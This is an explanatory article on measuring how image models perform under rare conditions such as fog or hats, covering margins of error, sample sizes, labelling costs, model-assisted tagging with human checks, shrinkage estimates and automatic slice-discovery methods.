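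CLIP's tags for these slices were poor. It tagged 7,393 photographs as women in hats, but the human tags include only 2,947, so at most 40% of its tags for that slice can be right. With tags this poor, an average error of 10 points is decent.

The table probably exaggerates how often the correction overshoots. It lists the slices that rank highest after correction, and a slice is more likely to rank high if the formula has overestimated its error. All seven slices also involve hats, so they share many photographs and are closer to one test than to seven.

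The correction also helped reject a misleading result. The slice with the highest observed error was people with hats and pale skin, but CLIP is bad at recognising pale skin. This made the correction's denominator too close to zero, so the method discarded the slice.

Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is reasonable for deciding whether a model needs more work, but less so for deciding where to start. People without beards ranked first in the corrected figures, at 69%, while women were at 61%. The true figures are 51% for people without beards and 69% for women, so engineers who followed the corrected ranking would have started with the wrong group.

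When a slice is small, a person can check every image instead. Checking the 200 images tagged "fog" in the earlier example would take an afternoon at most and would remove the 80 that were mistagged. But the model is wrong on only 25% of the remaining 120, compared with 40% of all foggy images, because the worst cases were never tagged. Someone would have to search the 1,800 images tagged "not fog" to find those, and only one in 20 of these images is foggy.

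## How many examples does each condition need, and what does labelling cost?

A condition with few examples gives only a rough score, even if every tag is right. In ImageNet-X, for example, brighter lighting is the top factor for 45 of the 50,000 images. A model that gets 36 of those right scores 80%, but it could easily score 70% or 90% on another 45 such images.

### The margin of error

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats test questions as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. The *standard error* is then the typical distance between the measured score and the score on that larger set.

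To derive it, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and let p be the accuracy. A right answer is 1 − p from the average and a wrong one is p from it, so the average squared distance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). Averaging n independent answers divides this by n, and taking the square root gives:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 standard errors on either side. For 45 images at 80% accuracy, the standard error is √(0.16/45) = 0.060, so the margin is about 12 points. The true accuracy could plausibly be from 68% to 92%.

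Turning the formula around gives the number of images needed for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ margin²

A margin of error of 3 percentage points requires about 683 images (3.84 × 0.16/0.0009). Halving the margin requires four times as many. If only 45 images in 50,000 show the condition, finding 683 by picking images at random means looking through about 760,000.

The simple formula fails for very high scores. If a model gets all 45 images right, the formula gives a margin of zero, even though a model with a true accuracy of 93.6% would get all 45 right one time in 20. The Wilson interval, a slightly longer formula, avoids this problem.

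The formula also assumes that the examples are independent, but frames from the same drive through the same fog are not. Miller found a similar problem in DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for questions that share a passage made the standard error three times as large, so the test was about as informative as 1,000 unrelated questions. An evaluator with 683 foggy frames from two mornings should count the mornings as well as the frames.

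### Combinations and repeated tests

Suppose a driving test covers four kinds of weather, three times of day and five types of road. If each condition is equally common within its type, 3,415 images are enough to give every condition at least 683. But 683 images for each of the 60 combinations of weather, time and road would require 40,980 images.

Real combinations are rarely so evenly spread. If 2% of images show fog and 10% show night, and the two are unrelated, only 0.2% show both, so finding 683 such images means looking through about 340,000. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* describes a diabetes test set of 5,000 patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and six were Hispanic women over 80. Dividing the patients by sex, age and ethnicity gave 32 groups, a quarter of which had fewer than ten people.

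Testing more slices also raises the chance of a false alarm, meaning a reported difference that isn't there. Suppose a model is equally accurate under sixteen conditions, and an evaluator tests each one at the 5% level, which allows a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, so the chance of at least one is 56%. Slices that share images aren't independent, which changes the chance of at least one false alarm, but that chance can't exceed 16 × 5% = 80%.

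The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests and works whether or not the tests are independent. With sixteen tests, the threshold for each is 0.31%, and the multiplier in the margin of error rises from 1.96 to about 2.95. Keeping a 3-point margin then takes about 1,550 images per condition instead of 683. Software such as *evalci* (2026) can apply such corrections to a table of per-question results. Naming a few important conditions in advance, or retesting the worst slice on new images, costs less.

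Retesting matters because the lowest-scoring slice usually scores below its true accuracy. If a model's true accuracy is 80% on all sixteen slices and each has 45 images, the lowest score will average around 69%.

### Paired comparisons need fewer examples

When an evaluator scores the same examples before and after a change, much of the variation between easy and hard examples drops out. Miller's paired standard error is the standard deviation of the differences on each example, divided by √n. For right and wrong answers, let b be the share of examples that go from right to wrong and g the share that go from wrong to right. Each difference is −1, 0 or 1, so the average squared difference is b + g, and subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance:

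paired standard error = √((b + g − (b − g)²) ÷ n)

Suppose artificial fog lowers a model's accuracy from 80% to 77%, with 5% of the answers changing from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right. If each clear image is paired with its foggy version, the variance of the difference in correctness is 0.07 − 0.0009 = 0.069, so a 3-point margin of error requires 295 pairs. With separate sets of clear and foggy images, the variance would be 0.16 + 0.177 = 0.337, and the same margin would require 1,439 images in each set.

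Pairing saves this much only because most answers stayed the same. If the answers before and after were unrelated, the two formulas would give the same result.

The formula also applies to two models tested on the same images, where b and g are the shares that only one model or only the other gets right. A few hundred real foggy images may therefore be enough to tell which model is better in fog, even if they don't give a very precise estimate of either model's accuracy.

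With a margin of 3 points, about half of tests would miss a real 3-point drop. To catch it in four tests out of five, the evaluator has to replace the multiplier 1.96 with 2.80, which takes about 600 pairs in this example. Miller works through a case that needs 969 questions because the differences vary more, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

If new questions are hard to find, an evaluator can ask a language model the existing ones several times. In Miller's example of two models and 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. Repetition reduces only the randomness in the answers, so it doesn't help when testing an image classifier that always gives the same answer to the same photograph.

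### What does a tag cost?

The main costs multiply:

cost = examples screened × tags per example × taggers per tag × price per tag + guidelines, training and checking

Most of the recent published prices are for labelling text. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people and a model labelled TikTok comments for hate speech. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) priced marking the opinions in a text and what each one is about. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), people judged whether "they" referred to one person or several. *CrowdAgent* (2025) cites a Chinese crowdsourcing platform's price for simple tasks.

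| Study | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| *CrowdAgent* | $0.015 per simple item | |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | $0.083 per label | $0.001 (GPT-5.2) |
| *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* | $0.41 per answer, $0.93 per usable answer | |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | £0.41 for three people's answers | at most $0.0025 (self-hosted model), about $0.36 (GPT-5.2 Pro) |

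The highest price for human labelling is about 60 times the lowest, mostly because the tasks differ. Labelling times also vary widely. Labelling one detection from a parking sensor took at most 4.67 seconds in *Parking Space Ground Truth Test Automation by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), each "they" question took people 36 to 72 seconds, and each OOD-CV image took 15 minutes.

When a condition is rare, nearly all of the labelling cost comes from images that turn out not to show it. Having one person search 760,000 images for a rare condition would cost $11,400 at $0.015 per image, or about $63,000 at $0.083. Having three people tag each image would triple either figure. At 4.67 seconds per image, one pass would take nearly 1,000 hours. But if someone already had the 683 images that show the condition, three people could tag them all for about $170, even at the higher price.

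Guidelines, training and checking are harder to price, and they can change which option is cheapest. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* had to pay all its crowdworkers but used answers only from those it retained, which raised the price per usable answer from $0.41 to $0.93. Local students cost $0.69 per answer, which made them cheaper than the crowdworkers after this increase.

The number of labelling decisions also depends partly on how the tags are applied. If an expert considered each of TracKlinic's 776,000 frames separately, six tags per frame would require about 4.7 million decisions. Marking the first and last frame of each occlusion requires far fewer.

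### 300,000 tags for $189

Rädsch, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps*, kept labelling costs down by asking people only for what a computer couldn't work out. They built seven test sets, on subjects such as wildlife, kitchens and street scenes, from 1,704 images containing 21,300 objects. Each object has 15 tags, which makes about 300,000 in total.

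People supplied three of the 15 tags: whether something hides part of the object, whether the image edge cuts it off, and which way it faces. Up to five people judged each one, and the annotation company stopped asking once four agreed. Nine more tags, such as the object's brightness, its relative size and whether it touches another object, came from rules. The last three came from an existing model that estimates depth. Computing the tags for all seven test sets took about 35 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. The human tags took two days and cost about $27 per test set, or $189 in total.

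The $189 price is too low to budget from. If people tagged every object, it works out to 0.3 cents per finished tag and less than a tenth of a cent per judgement. It also leaves out two large pieces of human work. Applying the rules requires an outline of every object, which Rädsch and colleagues took from existing datasets. They also collected 162,946 human answers to the finished test questions to measure how hard and ambiguous the questions were.

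The division of labour is still worth copying. A program can calculate brightness, contrast and size for a whole test set in minutes. The labelling budget can then go to conditions that need human judgement, such as fog, which a program can't detect from outlines.

### Use what the camera recorded

Labels for time and place can often be taken from existing records instead of being added by hand. *TimeSpot* (2026) tests whether models can tell when and where a photograph was taken. It gets the month from the timestamp, the season from the month and hemisphere, and the phase of daylight from the height of the sun. People then compare these labels with the shadows, vegetation and weather in the image, and reject images whose records are corrupt.

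This saving assumes that the record is right and that it describes what the image shows. A photograph taken at noon in an unlit cellar is dark even if its timestamp is correct. Relying on weather records is riskier than relying on timestamps, as the Japanese dashcam study showed.

Even an unreliable record can reduce the number of images people have to check. If a weather report or a cheap automatic tagger picks out a set of images in which one in ten shows the rare condition, people have to check about 6,830 images to find 683, instead of 760,000. This assumes that the images of the condition it picks out are no easier for the model than those it misses.

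### Collect more of the rare condition, then reweight

An evaluator can also deliberately give a rare condition more than its natural share of the test set. Suppose fog appears in 2% of images, a model is right on 60% of those and 95% of the rest, and there is money for 1,366 task labels:

| How to spend the labels | Foggy images | Margin in fog | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 27 | 18.5 points | 1.2 points |
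| Neyman allocation | 60 | 12.4 points | 1.2 points |
| Half on fog | 683 | 3.7 points | 1.6 points |

Making fog examples half of the test set makes the fog score five times as precise and reduces the precision of the overall score by less than half a point. The plain average of this test set would be 77.5%, so the evaluator has to weight the fog score by 2% and the non-fog score by 98%, which gives the correct overall accuracy of 94.3%. If nobody knows how common fog is, the evaluator can't calculate a valid overall score, though the fog score is still valid.

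*Neyman allocation*, the rule in the middle row, assigns labels to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by the spread of its results. *TS-Neyman* (2026) recommends a version that estimates the spread as labels come in. The rule is the best way to estimate the overall average, but it gives small groups few labels, so it's wrong for scoring each condition.

Large reported savings often concern the overall average too. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, grouped images by how likely the model seemed to get them right, then sampled from every group. This needed about a tenth as many labels as random sampling on one set of small photographs, a fifth as many on pictures of cars, and no fewer on a third dataset. The method works well when the model's confidence predicts its mistakes, which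 is doubtful under an unfamiliar condition.

### Let a model tag everything and people check a sample

Models can be far cheaper than people, but the saving depends on the model. In the hate-speech study, GPT-5.2 cost about an eightieth as much as a person. In the opinion study, GPT-5.2 Pro's estimated price is about two thirds that of three people. For short videos, *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (2026) reports that commercial models cost 34% to 51% as much as people per video, and a locally run model 6.8%. People still handled some of the videos, so using the local model saved 25% to 79% overall.

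*Are Multimodal Large Language Models Good Annotators for Image Tagging?* (Xie, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model can tag the objects in photographs for as little as a thousandth of the human cost, at 50% to 80% of human quality. Asking a separate yes-or-no question for each of 80 objects took about 14 times as much computing as asking one question that listed them all. Asking the single question first, then yes-or-no questions about only the likely objects, took a tenth as much computing as the 80 questions and was more accurate. The model was much worse at tagging unusual objects. With yes-or-no questions, its average precision was 77% on a dataset of common objects and 37% on one with many uncommon or ambiguous objects. Models may well be worse at labelling rare conditions too.

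Cheap tags therefore need human checks. In the earlier set of 2,000 images, the precision correction gave an error rate in fog of 24% instead of the true 40%. In *two-phase sampling*, the evaluator collects cheap information on every example and expensive information on a random sample.

Suppose a person checks all 200 images tagged "fog" and a random 600 of the 1,800 tagged "not fog". The first group contains 120 foggy images, 30 of which the model got wrong. The 600 will contain about 30 foggy images, about 18 of which the model got wrong. Each of the 600 represents three images, so the estimated totals are 120 + 90 = 210 foggy images and 30 + 54 = 84 errors. This gives an error rate of 84/210 on foggy images, which equals the true rate of 40%.

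This works without any assumption about how the tagger's mistakes relate to the model's, because the person finds some of the missed fog and can see how the model did on it. It takes 800 checks instead of 2,000, but it adds uncertainty of about 6.6 points either way, on top of the 6.6 points that 210 foggy images would leave even if someone had checked everything. Checking 800 images at random would add 8.1 points, so this rather poor tagger helps only a little, and a better one would help more.

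The same idea saves on task labels. A model marks every answer, people mark a random sample, and the difference between them corrects the average:

estimated accuracy = average machine verdict on all examples + average of (human verdict − machine verdict) on the checked ones

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) made this method popular in machine learning. In each of its applications, using the machine's answers uncorrected gave a confidence interval that missed the true value. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, notes that survey statisticians have had the same formula for averages since 1976.

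Suppose a model marks 10,000 answers and passes 82% of them. People check 500 of these and find that the model wrongly passed 7% and wrongly failed 3%. The corrected accuracy is 82 − 7 + 3 = 78%, with a margin of error of about 2.8 points. The 500 human verdicts alone would give a margin of 3.6 points, and reducing it to 2.8 would take about 840 human verdicts. The software in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) does this calculation in advance, and its formulas give the ordinary sample size when the model's marks are uninformative.

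Mozer's most important warning for robustness tests is that a single correction can leave comparisons between conditions wrong. Suppose the machine's scores are 6 points too high in fog and 2 points too high in clear air. One correction calculated from all the checked examples moves both scores by the same amount, so the gap between them stays wrong by 4 points, however many examples people check. The evaluator therefore needs a separate sample of checked examples for each condition, and has to use it to correct that condition's score.

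The examples to check also have to be chosen at random, or at least with known probabilities. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, show that if the chance of checking an example depends on the unknown answer itself, every method they consider gives biased results, even using human labels alone. They also warn that reusing the machine's training data for the checks makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

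Having people check only the cases in which the tagger is unsure is a sensible way to clean up tags. In the parking study, this took 7.7 minutes for the main set of test drives and produced labels with an average F1 of 90%. However, it misses the mistakes the tagger makes confidently. Also checking a small random sample of the confident cases would show how common those mistakes are.

Zhu and Gligorić (2026), in *Paying for Too Many Tokens?*, show why even accurate model labels need this correction. They had GPT-4o-mini label the feelings of characters in 900 short clips from the television series *Friends*, then asked whether main characters expressed negative feelings more often than supporting ones. According to the human labels, they did. The most accurate set-up, which used only the transcript, gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. The corrected estimate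 had the right sign, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include large effects in both directions. Correcting with a small sample of checks can therefore prevent a confident wrong conclusion but still leave the direction of the effect uncertain.

The study also found that arranging sixteen video frames in a single image used about 15% as many tokens (the units providers charge for) as the full video, and the labels were almost as good. This method suits a lasting condition, such as night, better than an occlusion that could occur between two frames.

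### Borrow information from other slices

When no more examples are available, a statistical model can use the other slices to steady a small one. The simplest version is *shrinkage*, which moves each slice's score towards the overall score:

estimate = overall score + w × (slice score − overall score)

w = variance between slices ÷ (variance between slices + squared standard error of the slice)

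Suppose overall accuracy is 80% and the true accuracies of different slices typically lie about 5 points from it. A model gets 27 of 45 bright images right, or 60%. The slice's standard error is about 6 points, so the weight on its own accuracy is w = 25/(25 + 35.6) = 0.41, and the estimated accuracy on bright images is 72%. With 683 images and the same 60%, w would be 0.91 and the estimate about 62%.

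*A structured regression approach* does this more flexibly, by predicting each group's score from the effects of single attributes, such as age, and from other information, such as previous hospital visits. It also adjusts each group's prediction individually, but penalises large effects so that the model uses them only when the data support them. In repeated draws of 5,000 patients from a much larger dataset, its estimates were far closer to the truth than scores calculated separately for each group, especially for groups of 25 or fewer. Two standard shrinkage methods did about as well. *SureMap* (2024), another method of this kind, also improved estimates most for the groups with the least data.

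The structured regression improves the estimates more than it reduces their uncertainty. Its confidence intervals were at most 20% narrower than the ordinary ones, because six patients still provide very little information. It detected no difference between groups on several measures, and the paper rightly interprets the wide intervals as a sign of too little data rather than as proof that the groups are equal.

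Shrinkage also helps when the worst slice looks worse than it really is. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) simulated clinical trials of a drug that did not work in one subgroup. Estimating each subgroup separately identified that subgroup as the worst in 51% of trials, and the 95% interval for whichever subgroup looked worst contained the true effect only 81% of the time. One shrinkage method identified the right subgroup in 65% of trials.

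All of these methods assume that the slices have something in common. If the model is right on only 60% of bright images, the estimate of 72% understates the problem by more than half. This error is largest when a condition is both rare and unlike the others. An evaluator who uses shrinkage should therefore report the raw count, 27 out of 45, beside the estimate. If a failure in bright light could hurt someone, the raw count is reason enough to photograph more bright scenes.

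## What about variation that nobody thought to label?

An evaluator can photograph more bright scenes only if "brighter" is already on the list of conditions. If a model fails under a condition that has no tag, none of the scores described so far will reveal the problem.

### Where the list comes from

For a system with a defined job, engineers can start from the operational design domain, which lists the conditions the system is meant to work in, and turn each condition into a tag. Gannamaneni and colleagues based their tags for pedestrians on a published catalogue of road users, which covers dimensions such as age, clothing colour and how much of the person is hidden. They report that ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, and 2023 work by the European aviation regulator EASA both stress complete, good-quality data, and that work of this kind mostly relies on operational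 design domains. Such a list ties each score to a safety requirement, but it includes only the conditions that the people who wrote it foresaw.

Known failures are another source of conditions to label. A radiologist thought of the chest-drain tag after looking through a model's mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this on a larger scale in *GH-ESD*. They ran five models on more than 12,000 images and pooled the mistakes. Three senior researchers then wrote 42 descriptions of what went wrong, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching objects to the descriptions. These conditions matter to those five models, but a later model may fail in other ways.

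Evaluators can also ask annotators to describe what they see. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues checked the twenty most common short summaries from ImageNet-X's annotators (the paper prints nineteen) and found that all of them fell within the sixteen factors. The summaries included "top-view", "grass", "black", "close-up" and "person".

This shows that the list covers the differences people mention most, but not that it is complete. None of the printed words refers to lighting, texture, shape or style, so they would all still have fit the list if the researchers had forgotten those four factors. Texture was one of the models' worst weaknesses, so a factor can matter a great deal even if it rarely appears in the summaries.

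The form also put the sixteen boxes first and then asked annotators to say more about their selections, which would have steered them towards the existing factors. And people describe only what they notice. They might overlook a slight blur, for example, which none of the sixteen definitions mentions but which could easily confuse a model.

### Searching combinations of existing tags

*Slice discovery* is an automatic search for groups of examples on which a model does badly. If the examples already have tags, the search can go through combinations that nobody thought to check, such as fog at night on a wet road. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, give each combination a score that rewards a high error rate and penalises a small slice:

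score = α × (error ratio − 1) − (1 − α) × (test set size ÷ slice size − 1)

The user chooses α, the weight on errors. For model A in fog, the error ratio is 4.7 and the test set is ten times the size of the slice. With α = 0.95, the score is 0.95 × 3.7 − 0.05 × 9 = 3.1.

SliceLine returns only slices that score above zero, and no slice can do so when α is 0.5, the default listed in the published algorithm. At that value, the score is half the error ratio minus half of (test set size ÷ slice size), and, as the fog example showed, the error ratio can never be the larger of the two.

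The number of combinations grows very fast, but SliceLine can skip most of them without missing any of the highest-scoring slices. "Fog at night" can't contain more images, or more mistakes, than "fog". If fog is below the minimum size, every combination that includes it is too small as well.

The default minimum slice size is 32 examples or 1% of the test set, whichever is larger. For the 50,000 images in ImageNet-X, the minimum is 500, which would exclude eight of the sixteen top-factor slices, including texture and object blocking. An evaluator who cares about rare conditions has to lower the minimum.

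SliceLine's results are easy to understand because each one is a combination of predefined tags, but this also means it can't find a condition that has no tag. Gannamaneni and colleagues, who run SliceLine on tags made by CLIP, acknowledge this limit and say that methods without tags could find more novel weaknesses.

### Searching without tags

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, introduced one of the best-known of these methods. DOMINO works in three steps:

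1. It turns every image into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar images have similar vectors. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, which also places text in the same space, so the vector for the word "beach" lies near those of beach photographs.
2. It sorts the images into clusters. Each cluster has a typical vector, a typical mix of task labels and a typical mix of the tested model's answers. Images therefore tend to end up together if they look alike and the model makes the same kind of mistake on them. A setting controls how much the mistakes count compared with appearance.
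3. It describes each cluster. It averages the vectors in the cluster, subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class, and picks the phrase whose vector best matches what is left. For a cluster of cows by the sea, subtracting the average cow should leave mostly sea and sand, and the best match might be "beach".

The phrases come from a list prepared in advance, so DOMINO can group images by a type of variation that isn't on the list but can't name it.

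To test the method, Eyuboglu and colleagues made 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. The weak slice was rare in training, was affected by a misleading correlation (as with chest drains), or had many wrong task labels. DOMINO found the slice in 36% of cases, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase DOMINO ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of weakness.

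The tool missed nearly two thirds of the known weaknesses. On photographs with misleading correlations, it also did worse than a simple baseline that sorts images by their task label and the model's answer. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like this could give people a false sense of security.

### Did they find the hats?

Gannamaneni and colleagues compared DOMINO with two other methods, Spotlight and SVM FD, on the celebrity photographs they had used to test their precision correction. Spotlight looks for dense regions of high error in the tested model's internal representation, but doesn't describe them. SVM FD looks for a direction in CLIP's space that separates the model's failures from its successes. The five worst slices all involved people in hats, according to the human tags.

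For each method, the researchers took the top-ranked group and measured its overlap with each of those five slices. The overlap is the number of images in both groups divided by the number in at least one, so 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | Images in top group | Error rate | Share of all errors | Overlap with the five worst tagged slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOMINO | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13 to 0.24 |
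| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.31 to 0.32 |
| SVM FD | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11 to 0.16 |

(SVM FD's 24% fits its other figures only if it ran on about half of the photographs, so its row may not be strictly comparable.)

The low overlaps could mean that the methods worked as intended and found real weaknesses that the tags don't cover, or that they mostly collected mistakes without finding anything a person could act on. Gannamaneni and colleagues allow for the first explanation but lean towards the second. They found DOMINO's descriptions too generic to help, and they struggled to say what made each group distinctive when they looked through samples from it. They also doubt that a single concept could explain 64% of a model's errors.

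But the overlap measure makes the methods look worse than they were, because it falls whenever two groups differ in size. There are only 2,947 women in hats, so the overlap would have been 0.25 even if DOMINO's group had contained all of them.

The published sizes allow a fairer calculation. The fifth-worst slice is people in hats who aren't bald, with 9,795 images. For an overlap of 0.31, about 3,280 of these must be in Spotlight's group, making up 81% of it, compared with 5% of all the photographs. Spotlight had therefore largely found the hats, and someone who scrolled through its images with that question in mind would probably have noticed. SVM FD's description also mentioned hats.

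The evidence against DOMINO is stronger. By the same calculation, about 36% of its group are people in hats who aren't bald. Even if the tested model got all of those wrong, more than 3,000 of its roughly 7,250 mistakes on the group must involve other people. The model also classified many people as hairstyles, such as "pompadour", so DOMINO's group may well combine several problems that need different fixes.

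### Newer methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 do better than DOMINO on slices researchers already know about. The usual measure is *precision at 10*. For each known slice, the evaluator takes the discovered group that matches it best and checks how many of that group's ten most typical images belong to the slice.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, link each image to its nearest neighbours and search for a group with both high error and many links between its members. On Eyuboglu and colleagues' test cases, this method scored 61% for rare slices and 47% for misleading correlations, compared with 53% and 36% for DOMINO.

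*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) groups a model's failures by the concepts involved. It uses models that first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then work out the answer from those. On a test of birds against misleading backgrounds, it scored 83% with one type of training, while DOMINO scored 62%. It also found that a model adding two digits systematically read a right-hand 3 as a 2, a weakness that nobody had built in.

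This approach needs a good list of concepts, and that list can be incomplete just as the labels can. In the bird test, the list already included the backgrounds. For groups that matched no known slice, Konforti and colleagues had nothing to score against, so they judged those groups only by looking at examples.

Zhang and colleagues use a language model to generate descriptions of possible failures. A vision-language model then rates how well each object fits each description, and the method keeps a description only if errors become more common as the fit improves. On the object-detection half of the 42 expert-written descriptions, the method scored 73%, while HiBug2, which generates tags and searches their combinations, scored 63%.

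Most of the 73% came from failures that a well-informed person could have listed in advance. Descriptions from the language model's general knowledge scored 62% alone, while those built from the images scored 21%. More surprising failures couldn't count towards the score, because the researchers had replaced every model error outside the expert-defined slices with the correct answer.

Scores from different papers can't safely be compared either. On the bird test, DOMINO scored between 53% and 72% in Konforti and colleagues' experiments, depending on the model, but 100% in Zhang and colleagues'.

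As Yu and colleagues point out, a benchmark made from existing tags may overlook failures that the tags don't capture. This limitation applies to all of these tests. We know fairly well how often the methods rediscover a tagged weakness, but much less about how often they find an untagged one.

There are some weaknesses that none of these methods can find. If a test set has no photographs of hail, searching the model's failures on it won't reveal a problem with hail. The vectors can also leave out the property that causes the failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* argues that a model's internal representation often suppresses the irregularities in the image signal that make the model fail, in which case no clustering of that representation can find them.

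People can identify some of the variation that the search misses. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) clusters an object detector's mistakes and explains them in words. It also lets experts type in their own guess about what makes the detector fail and see how it does on matching images.

### From a group of failures to a tag

Before a discovered group can be used as a condition, someone has to describe what its images have in common, and even an accurate description can lead to a wrong conclusion. Suppose 400 test images show wet cobblestones and a model gets 40 of them wrong, or 10%, which is about its usual error rate. A method that tends to select mistakes might return a group of 30 of those failures and 20 of the successes. "Wet cobblestones" accurately describes every image in the group, but it would be wrong to conclude from the group's 60% error rate that the model has trouble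 with wet cobblestones.

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how often this kind of mistake happens. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs chosen by DOMINO, by a similar method called PlaneSpot, or at random from the model's errors, and described where they thought the model did badly. The researchers then looked for more images that fitted each description. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the whole class.

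Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching images to test, 73% were correct for DOMINO, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random errors. Only DOMINO's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The matching images seem to come from the photographs the methods had searched, so they may include some of the original failures, and the rates could be lower on new photographs.

Descriptions that fitted their group well were about as likely to be correct as descriptions overall. When at least 15 of the 20 images matched, 60% of the descriptions were correct, compared with 61% for all descriptions of DOMINO and PlaneSpot groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the groups.

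A tag therefore needs a written definition that other people can apply. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which studies failures of AI agents, requires a definition to fit every failure in the group and exclude the most similar failures outside it, then tests the definition on held-out failures. For a "wet cobblestones" tag, the similar cases to check might be dry cobblestones and wet asphalt. If the model fails on those too, the definition is probably too narrow or describes the wrong thing.

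The evaluator then needs fresh examples, including ones the model gets right. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) makes the general point that an explanation proposed from a model's results needs separate validation. Otherwise the evaluator tests the explanation on examples already selected to make it look good, and a search through thousands of groups will always turn up some that look bad by chance.

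An engineer could settle on a definition of "wet cobblestones", then have someone who hasn't seen the model's answers tag 100 new images that fit it. If the model gets about 10 wrong, the engineer can drop the idea. If it gets 40 wrong, "wet cobblestones" belongs on the list of conditions, and the evaluator can score it like the others.
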